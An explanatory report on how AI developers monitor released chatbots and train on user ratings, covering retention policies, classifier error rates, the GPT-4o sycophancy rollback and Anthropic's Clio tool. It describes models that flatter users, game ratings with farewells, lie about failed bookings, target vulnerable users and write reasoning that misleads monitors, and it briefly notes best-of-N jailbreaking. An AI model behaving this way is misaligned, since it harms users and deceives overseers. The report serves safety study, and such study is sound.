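# User feedback and usage monitoring in frontier AI safety, and why they do not replace external review

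## What developers and outsiders can see after a model is released

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to what people type and, increasingly, carries out tasks on a computer for them. The companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), test each model before releasing it. After release, many people use the model for purposes the tests didn't cover, and the companies keep learning about its faults from that use.

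Researchers call collecting information about a model after its release post-deployment monitoring. Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue in *Safe beyond sale* that nobody can reliably predict many of an AI system's harms before release, because its performance may change in a new setting or when someone connects it to a web browser or another tool. Drug regulators work on a similar assumption. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, keeps monitoring how medicines affect the general population after they go on sale.

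Production traffic is the conversations and tasks that real users run on a released model, as opposed to tests. Usage monitoring is the developer's own examination of that traffic, by software or by people. It uses interaction data, which is the record of what users typed and what the model answered, along with any tool calls (commands the model sends to other software, such as a web search) and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

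### The signals that reach a developer

The most deliberate signal users give is explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, a choice between two answers shown side by side, or a written complaint. If someone burns a loaf of bread because a recipe gave the wrong oven temperature, and comes back to click thumbs down, the developer learns that this person disliked that answer. But feedback doesn't reveal mistakes that users fail to notice, and a user who is confidently given the wrong date for a battle may well click thumbs up. The people who click are also not a random sample of the product's users.

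Developers can collect usage statistics without users having to click a feedback button. These statistics count how many people use the model, how long they stay, and how often they ask the model to redo an answer. Suppose that after an update, twice as many people who ask a tax question leave after one reply. The counts don't show whether the new replies are so good that one is enough or so bad that people give up.

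A classifier is a program that sorts messages or accounts into categories, such as "possible self-harm". It can process far more traffic than people could read, so it is the natural tool for estimating how common something is. It flags some harmless messages and misses some harmful ones. A pupil who asks how mustard gas worked, for a history essay, may set off a weapons classifier. Someone who describes a plan to hurt himself in unfamiliar slang may not set off any classifier. A classifier also detects only what fits the categories somebody thought to define.

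Developers have to read conversations to find faults that ratings and flags miss. For example, a traveller may thank the model for a bus timetable that it made up. Staff or contractors read a sample of conversations, and once they have identified a fault, they can use a grader, a language model told to judge whether an answer shows that fault, to search for more cases. Reading a sample is a poor way to find rare faults, because a few hundred conversations drawn at random will almost certainly not include a fault that occurs once in 100,000.

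Agents, which are models that carry out tasks rather than only answer, also leave a log of their actions. For example, a user might ask an agent to clear old newsletters out of a mailbox, and the agent might also delete an unpaid invoice, then report that it has finished. The mistake wouldn't be apparent from the chat, but the log would include the command that deleted the invoice. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the steps its systems take on a task, including "model thinking steps", among the data the company collects. But a developer often can't tell from an action log alone whether the user wanted the action or what resulted from it, such as whether the invoice went unpaid.

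Reports from users, researchers and the press can fill that gap. A mother might describe what a chatbot told her son and what he did next, a researcher might send a prompt that gets around a safeguard, or a newspaper might call for comment. These people may know what happened after the conversation ended, when much of the harm occurs. But their reports don't show how common a problem is, since ten complaints in a week could reflect ten cases or ten thousand.

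In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) call most of this application usage information. They distinguish it from integration information (which businesses and sectors have built a model into their products) and from information on impacts and incidents. They think all of this information is more useful when linked, for instance when someone connects an incident to the log of the use behind it. They also point out that the developer doesn't always hold the usage data. When a person practises a language in Duolingo Max, which runs on GPT-4, Duolingo receives the data. The company hosting the model processes it too, but Duolingo and its users often expect privacy from the host. If someone downloads an openly available model and runs it on their own hardware, the developer may see nothing.

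### One conversation, from the prompt to its deletion

Suppose that someone with a personal account asks a chatbot about a rash. The company stores the question and the answer, and how long it keeps them depends on what the user and the company do next. The periods in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and in Google's notice run from three days to seven years:

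| Service | Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT | Temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| Claude | Saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Claude | De-identified copy for training, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years |
| Claude | Chat that the user rated | 5 years |
| Claude | Chat that safety software flagged | Up to 2 years; the classifier's scores up to 7 |
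| Gemini | Saved chat | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Gemini | Temporary chat, or any chat with the "Keep Activity" setting off | 72 hours |
| Gemini | Chat that a human reviewer has read | Up to 3 years |

All three companies reserve the right to keep some data longer for legal or security reasons. OpenAI's 30-day deletion does not apply to chats it has already de-identified, meaning stripped of account links and recognisable personal details. De-identification reduces the risk that someone will recognise the user but does not eliminate it. Deleting a Gemini chat does not delete the copy that a reviewer has read.

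A court can require a developer to keep chats it would otherwise delete. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats under a court order. OpenAI said at the time that the order did not change which chats it trained on.

Developers can read some users' chats, under restrictions that vary by company. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to do so on four grounds: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support and troubleshooting, handling legal matters, and improving its models, the last only if the user hasn't opted out. It logs each access. At Google, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors receive them. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before anyone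 reviews them for training, and limits that access to a small number of people, according to its article *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. It also studies usage in aggregate with a tool called Clio. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff see no raw conversations when they use Clio for research, though a separate safety version can link results back to accounts.

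Users can keep a chat out of training. ChatGPT has an opt-out, Claude a model-improvement setting, and Gemini the Keep Activity switch, and all three offer some form of temporary or incognito chat. These controls do not stop monitoring, though people easily assume they do. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use flagged conversations to train its safety team's models whatever the user's setting. Even when Keep Activity is off, Google still uses chats, partly through human review, to protect "Google, our users, and the public". Giving feedback can also partly override a user's choice. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if users who have opted out rate an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation. When Gemini users send feedback with Keep Activity off, they also share up to 24 hours of recent chats.

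Contracts can limit what developers see more than user settings can. When a customer such as a clinic sends prompts to OpenAI's models over an API (an interface for other programs), OpenAI does not train on the data unless the customer opts in. By default, though, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs under Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention, but they then become responsible for preventing misuse by their own users. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a similar 30-day period for its API, with zero retention by agreement. On its cloud platform, Google keeps prompts logged for abuse monitoring for up to 90 days. Customers can request an opt-out, and Google exempts those with a master agreement from this logging.

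Under zero retention, classifiers still check each request as it passes, but no record remains for someone to read later or search for patterns. Some misuse is visible only as a pattern across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, each of which may look harmless on its own, in the hope that one gets through.

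Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had answered this problem differently. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention by default for its most capable models. By default, none of its staff can read these business customers' retained conversations. Approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. OpenAI chose to keep zero retention and add what it calls Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a version in which automated systems look for patterns across conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff receive only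 the category and severity of an alert.

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option for using the generally available models in their own internal applications. It also announces a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, after which people may read what the classifiers flag. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, regardless of the customer's contract.

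Even the developer cannot read some of its production traffic, so any failure rate it calculates by reading stored conversations excludes that traffic.

### What an outsider has

A researcher, journalist or regulator without special access can test the public model, for example by sending it 500 questions about medicine doses and counting the wrong answers. Outsiders can't see how often users ask such questions, how they word them, or whether they act on the replies.

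Outsiders can also see the figures that developers choose to publish and the incident databases that civil-society groups build from public sources such as news reports. These databases help show what kinds of harm occur, but they are a poor measure of how often, because a case has to become public before anyone can enter it, and news outlets rarely report minor harms such as a wrong answer that wastes someone's afternoon.

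Conversations that users choose to share are the nearest thing outsiders have to production traffic. WildChat, a dataset of such conversations that Stein and colleagues hold up as a model for others, lets outsiders read real exchanges without asking a developer. But people who agree to share their conversations may well not be the people who talk to a chatbot about a divorce, so rates computed from donated chats may not hold for other users.

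Stein and Dunlop criticized AI companies in 2024 for declining commitments to share information with public bodies and for only partly meeting civil society's demands for transparency. But they also wrote that government scanning of everyone's chats limits political freedom. Companies have commercial reasons for withholding data, and some of their privacy reasons are good.

### Monitoring, publishing, testing and access

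Public statements about safety often don't distinguish between four activities. It helps to compare what each can reveal about how often a chatbot tells someone with a dangerous rash to wait and see.

A developer can monitor its own traffic to estimate how often its model gives dangerous answers, and it may get a good estimate without telling anyone. If it publishes a figure, say 2% of conversations about rashes, the company has still decided which conversations to include and what "dangerous" means. Readers know only what it chose to disclose about those decisions.

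External testing lets an outsider use the model directly. A dermatologist, for example, can write 200 cases, submit them and score the replies by her own standard. This shows her how the model handles her cases, but not how often such cases come up in real use or how badly real patients describe them. With independent access to interaction data, she could draw her own sample of real conversations, define what to count and count it herself. Her access is independent only if she decides what to sample and how to measure it. If the developer picks the 200 conversations she reads, she is only checking the developer's selection.

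A developer can let outsiders test its model, publish usage figures, or give outsiders access to usage data without doing the others. An outside laboratory invited to attack a model before release does not see how people use it, and publishing monthly figures does not give anyone a way to check them. External review is an assessment by people outside the developer who choose their own questions and can publish their findings. It can draw on testing, data access or both, and what it can establish depends heavily on which it uses.

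### Prevalence, recall, false positives and precision

Most published figures about monitoring measure one of four quantities. In an invented example, a service handles a million conversations a week, and in 1,000 of them a user shows signs of planning self-harm. Prevalence is the share in which the event occurs, here 0.1% of conversations. The shares of users, conversations and messages can differ widely for the same week, because one person in distress may hold thirty conversations, or mention the plan in a single message out of two hundred.

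The developer doesn't know about the 1,000 harmful conversations, but it has a classifier. If the classifier flags 900 of them, its recall (the share of harmful conversations it flags) is 90%. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, its false positive rate is 1%, which adds 9,990 conversations. Of the 10,890 flagged conversations, 900 are harmful, so the classifier's precision (the share of flagged conversations that are harmful) is about 8%.

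Eleven in twelve flags are false alarms, even with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, because harmless conversations outnumber the others by almost a thousand to one. If the event were ten times rarer, the same classifier's precision would fall below 1%. Anyone who took the share of flagged conversations (1.1%) for the prevalence would overestimate it by a factor of eleven.

A developer can check precision fairly easily by reading a sample of the flagged conversations and counting how many are real cases. Recall is harder to check because the 100 missed cases are somewhere among the 989,000 conversations that the classifier did not flag. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding even one missed case, and would have to read nearly 100,000 to expect to find ten. Outsiders can't run either check because they don't have access to the conversations,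 so they have to rely on the developer for both numbers.

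## Using ratings and A/B tests to change a model

Developers use ratings both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. During training, the developer pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. Before release, the developer gives the new version to a small group of users and compares its ratings with the old version's. If people tend to rate flattery highly, training on ratings can make the model more flattering, and a release test that relies on ratings won't catch the problem.

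### How a click becomes a reward

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to give good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first has the model imitate good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the company scores them using several reward signals, then updates the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

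Clicks can't act as a reward by themselves, because during this training the model keeps writing new answers that no user has seen. Developers therefore use a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate each answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on an answer to leave a heart. The team took a million examples from production traffic, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and labelled the answer 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team added examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. They then trained a small Llama model to predict the label and used its prediction as one of the rewards for a much larger Llama model. The larger model wrote four answers to each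 prompt and learned from the one with the highest score.

The team chose hearts partly because people who leave them tend to come back. New users who left hearts on a share of answers ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs up, and 7% lower for thumbs down. These are correlations, and someone who already likes the product may well leave more hearts and return more often, whatever the answers are like.

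### Who clicks, and on what

When users leave only one heart per thousand messages, the results depend heavily on who leaves them. At Meta, hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose that companionship chats and tax questions are equally common, and that users leave a heart on 1 in 500 companionship answers and 1 in 5,000 tax answers. Ten of every eleven hearts then come from companionship chats, so the reward model mostly learns what pleases people there. The developer may then use that reward model to train the model's answers to tax questions as well.

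Meta also labeled a response 0 if the user didn't react to it. If a user got a correct answer about a tax deadline and filed the form without reacting, that answer got the same label as one the user hated. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react to refusals with a heart. Han and colleagues tried filtering out such examples, saw little improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

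Ratings also depend on when users give them. Meta's users often left a heart as they said goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. People also usually rate advice before they have acted on it. A user may give a heart to a confident plan for confronting her landlord, then get an eviction notice a month later. Few people would go back to change the rating by then.

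### How much the ratings count

Developers rarely train a model on ratings alone, so the weight given to each reward matters. Suppose a man asks whether he should quit his job to sell candles, because three friends have bought some. A candid answer that tells him to wait until strangers are buying scores 1.0 on quality and 0.3 on predicted ratings. A flattering answer that praises his courage and mentions savings only in passing scores 0.7 on quality and 0.8 on predicted ratings.

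If ratings have weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer scores 1 − 0.7*w* and the flattering one scores 0.7 + 0.1*w*. The scores are equal when 0.8*w* = 0.3, or *w* = 0.375, so the flattering answer scores higher when ratings have more than 37.5% of the weight.

A developer can cross that line without meaning to. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.65 and ratings 0.35, so the candid answer wins. The developer then adds a reward with a weight of 0.1, perhaps based on side-by-side choices, that favours the same answers as the ratings. Signals of what users like now make up 41% of the total weight (0.45 of 1.1), up from 35%, so the flattering answer wins even though the weight on quality hasn't changed.

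Meta's experiment shows something similar in a real product. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Helpfulness scores were 4% lower than the baseline in the moderate version and 16% lower in the aggressive one, and both versions lost some safety. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which understates the 16% drop in helpfulness.

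The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, which sometimes replied to typed gibberish with a string of farewells. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model raises its score through a surface feature that went along with good ratings in the past, without giving better answers.

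### What an A/B test can detect

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to the current model or the new one and compares what they do. Random assignment should give both groups the same mix of lonely people, people doing their taxes and people who rate often, so a difference in ratings probably comes from the model. The test can't show what users who never rate responses thought, or whether the users who rated them were right.

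Han and colleagues gave each of their three versions at least a million real prompts. Users left 9.7% more hearts on the moderate version's answers than on the baseline's, and 28% more on the aggressive version's. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The baseline received hearts on 0.1% of its answers, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval ran from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The team assigned users to versions, and one user can leave many hearts.

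Rare harms barely change such averages. Suppose an update causes a serious harm in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, and every affected user switches from approving to disapproving. The approval rate falls by 0.05 percentage points. That is the largest drop these harms could cause, and the actual drop would be smaller because some harmed users will still click thumbs up. If 80% of users normally approve, a test with a million rated conversations in each group has a margin of error of about 0.11 points, twice the size of the maximum drop. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would require roughly five million in each group. If the update's friendlier tone also raises approval by one point, that gain is twenty times as large as the maximum drop.

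### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into several of these problems at once in spring 2025. It updates the models in ChatGPT without renaming them, and it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. For the April 2025 update, it combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when tested separately. They included fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

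The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. It did well on most offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each model before launch, and some reported that this one felt slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly name sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

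OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results and happy users against the impressions of a few testers. It chose to launch, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (instructions included in every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

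OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them.

OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Memory may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The company called this an early assessment, and its account contains no weights, no A/B figures and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. The explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic in the candle seller example, but outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

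OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement that week, had blamed "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change may help less than it sounds. At Meta, the hearts that led to cheerful farewells were also the clicks most strongly linked to users coming back. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that even users without AI-related delusions can form powerful bonds with these models. A person who returns every day for a year may be getting good help or may have become dependent, and retention figures don't distinguish between the two.

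### Which promises later system cards confirm

OpenAI promised that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also promised to add a sycophancy test to its release process, try some updates on volunteers first, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check some of these promises in system cards, the documents developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

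OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling production traffic and used the scores as a reward in training. On offline tests, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, OpenAI also scored a random sample of real answers and found sycophancy 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are better measurements than counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so 69% could mean a fall from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. It also didn't state whether it used the same scoring method for the training reward and for measuring the improvement.

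The LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive* raised the related concern that if developers penalise the flattery they can detect, models may learn a kind that users don't notice. The post still counted the drop in blatant flattery as a large short-term improvement. To test this concern, someone would have to look for flattery with a method that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

OpenAI has also improved its A/B tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced offline tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. By November 2025, according to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI was using A/B tests to estimate how often a new model responded badly to users who were in mental distress, becoming dependent or at risk of suicide. It warned that the estimates had "wide error bars" because such responses are rare and the tests small.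 GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, both offline (0.945 against 0.986, where higher is better) and in the A/B test, though OpenAI had low confidence in the A/B result. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating.

OpenAI made a similar decision in March 2026. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) lists declines on offline self-harm tests relative to GPT-5.2 Instant, including tests that simulate long conversations with a user. OpenAI reported that online testing had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and it shipped the model. This decision was better informed than the one in April 2025 because the online test measured harm, not just approval. But the card gives no sample size, and a small test that finds no increase in a rare event is weak evidence that there was none.

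OpenAI has been telling users about such declines, as it promised, but other promises are harder to check. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant mention no volunteer phase, no hands-on testing for personality and no sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy. A test for emotional reliance doesn't replace a sycophancy test, because a model can agree with a user's wrong reading of a contract even if the user has no attachment to the model. OpenAI may run a sycophancy test before each launch without publishing the result, but outsiders can't tell from the cards.

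### When only a few users get the bad answers

The April update was so flattering to so many people that OpenAI recognised the problem within days. A model that behaved badly with only a few users would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had shown in simulation how training on ratings could produce such a model.

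The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already gone through safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, the kind of label that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons provide. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times in each of four settings. The simulated users talked about a personal problem as if to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked political questions.

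In the booking setting, the model's tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. These behaviors appeared after only a few rounds of training.

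The team then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else. Williams and colleagues report that this also happened when the notes didn't describe the users as gullible. A model earns the highest reward by giving each user what that user will approve of. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

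The obvious remedies only partly worked. Much of the harmful behaviour remained even when the team made ordinary safety examples 75% of the training data. The team also had a stronger model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about completed bookings, but it then steered users away from booking at all, which the filter was worse at spotting. When the team let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, which could falsely reassure anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning.

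Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Finding the problem required examining the model's answers to the kind of user that appeared in its training. Williams and colleagues point out that only the developer can do this.

The study has obvious limits. No real people took part, and the team designed the simulated ratings to reward harm and concedes that one of the settings is unrealistic. The largest model tested, from Google's Gemma 2 family, had 27 billion parameters. The results don't measure how many real users would reward harmful advice, but they do show that a fairly simple training method can find such users if they exist and their messages reveal who they are.

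Meta's experiment is a kind of follow-up with real users, and it found a much milder failure. But Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, not type of user, so they wouldn't have noticed if a model treated a vulnerable minority of users differently.

### What user reports found at Anthropic

Feedback is still useful. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how user complaints in August 2025 led the company to three faults that its own tests had missed. All three were bugs in the systems that run Claude, rather than problems from the model's training.

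Starting on August 5, the first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The other two bugs began on August 25. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make Claude drop the most probable next word.

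Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, once they had become more frequent and persistent. The company's evaluations hadn't detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints also helped show how many models were affected. Anthropic had already reversed the word-selection change for one model when it noticed complaints about another, Opus 3, that were consistent with the same bug, and it reversed the change there on September 12. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, lists Opus 3 as affected from the same day.

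Anthropic's restrictions on reading chats slowed the work, because they are tightest for conversations that users haven't sent in as feedback. If a programmer complained on social media that Claude had started writing broken code, engineers often couldn't open the conversation unless the programmer had also submitted it by clicking thumbs down or using Claude Code's bug command. Anthropic has promised to build tools for investigating public complaints without weakening these restrictions, and to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

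Anthropic investigated because of the complaints, and people then worked out what was wrong. In the GPT-4o update, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data changed the model directly, and nobody judged whether each click was right. Even a mistaken complaint can be useful to an engineer who checks it. OpenAI uses error reports in a similar way, testing new models on de-identified conversations in which users flagged a factual mistake.

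### Checking a feedback signal before launch

Before a developer trains a model on user feedback, the easiest check is for staff to have the reward model score a few thousand answers, then read those with the highest and lowest scores. At Meta, staff would have found farewells near the top and some justified refusals with low scores. Staff can also write pairs of answers to the same question, one candid and one flattering, of equal length. If the reward model scores the flattering answer higher in most pairs, the developer should fix the feedback signal or give it very little weight.

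The developer can then train several versions that differ only in the weight on ratings, including one with zero weight, as Meta did. If an update combines several changes, the developer also needs versions that each leave one change out. If OpenAI had trained a version of the April update without the thumbs signal, it could have estimated how much the signal contributed.

Developers should test each version for faults that users tend to like. To check for sycophancy, a tester can ask a question neutrally, then again with a mistaken opinion attached ("I'm fairly sure antibiotics will cure my flu"), and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. To look for the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, the tester keeps the question the same and changes the description of the user from independent to heavily reliant on the chatbot. The developer should keep these prompts, and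 the grader that scores the answers, out of training. Someone should also read the training conversations that earned the highest rewards, since a general benchmark may miss what the model learned from them. Before release, OpenAI estimates how often a model will produce disallowed content on typical traffic.

Before an A/B test starts, the team should write down which harms it will count and the smallest increase the test could detect. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a harm from 1 in 2,000 conversations to 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 conversations in each group, the team can expect about 5 cases from the old model and 10 from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 in each group, it can expect about 50 and 100, a difference that would hardly ever be due to chance. If the A/B test can't be that large, the developer can release the update to 1% of users,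 then 5%, then 20%, and count harms at each stage. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached all users in two days, before the company had watched it for a weekend.

When experienced testers report that a model feels off, the team should hold the launch until someone has read enough of the model's conversations to identify the fault or rule one out. The team should also decide in advance who can stop the launch, because it is hard to argue for a delay once the A/B results are positive.

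## Finding and counting harmful conversations

An A/B test can count only the harms that a team has already defined. OpenAI, for instance, wasn't testing for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Once a model is in use, developers have to look for problems nobody has defined yet and count the ones they know about. These jobs need different methods, and a tool that is good at finding a problem may give a badly wrong estimate of how common it is.

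### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find problems that nobody has defined. Claude reads a large sample of conversations and sorts them by topic, so that staff can browse the topics without opening the chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

Claude first answers a set of questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Tamkin and colleagues call the answers facets. Ordinary software computes simple facets, such as the number of turns. In one of the paper's examples, from the public dataset WildChat, a user pasted in a quiz question about the American colonists' complaints against England. Claude's summary was that the user wanted answers to multiple-choice questions about colonial history.

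Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. It groups the embeddings into clusters with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. A large run can have many thousands of clusters.

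A larger Claude model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description. The colonists question ended up in a cluster about multiple-choice questions on history and politics. Finally, Clio groups the clusters into broader ones. The history and politics cluster belongs to one for multiple-choice questions on any subject, which in turn belongs to one for academic writing, research and education. A run on 100,000 conversations, with perhaps a thousand small clusters under ten broad headings, cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

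Analysts see the clusters as a map or a tree. They can colour them by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused, and look more closely at anything odd.

Four filters are meant to keep private details from reaching the analysts:

1. Claude leaves private details out of each conversation summary.
2. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
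3. Claude leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions.
4. Claude checks the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any that still contain private details.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the filters on 5,000 conversations. Details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The judge was also a Claude model, which had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

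Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results of Clio's safety version, which they can link to accounts. This version runs without the second and fourth filters, because a minimum cluster size could hide a few accounts working together.

### How accurate the sorting is

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio by hand and with synthetic data. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude left some requests out. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

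For the second check, Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics, and Clio sorted them. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a similar set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly because Claude is evasive about such subjects and wrote poorer examples, and partly because some of the 18 harmful topics overlapped.

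For safety work the 84% matters more than the 94%, and even the 84% may be too high. Claude both wrote and sorted the test conversations, and real users write less neatly. Each harmful topic also had about a thousand conversations on average, enough to form a cluster, so the test doesn't show what happens to a harm that appears in only three.

### The abuse and the classifier errors that Clio exposed

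Clio's clearest successes involved abuse that is invisible in any single chat. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each chat on its own would have looked like an ordinary marketing request. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter write-up for general readers, dates the discovery of this spam network to late September 2024. Clio also revealed a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

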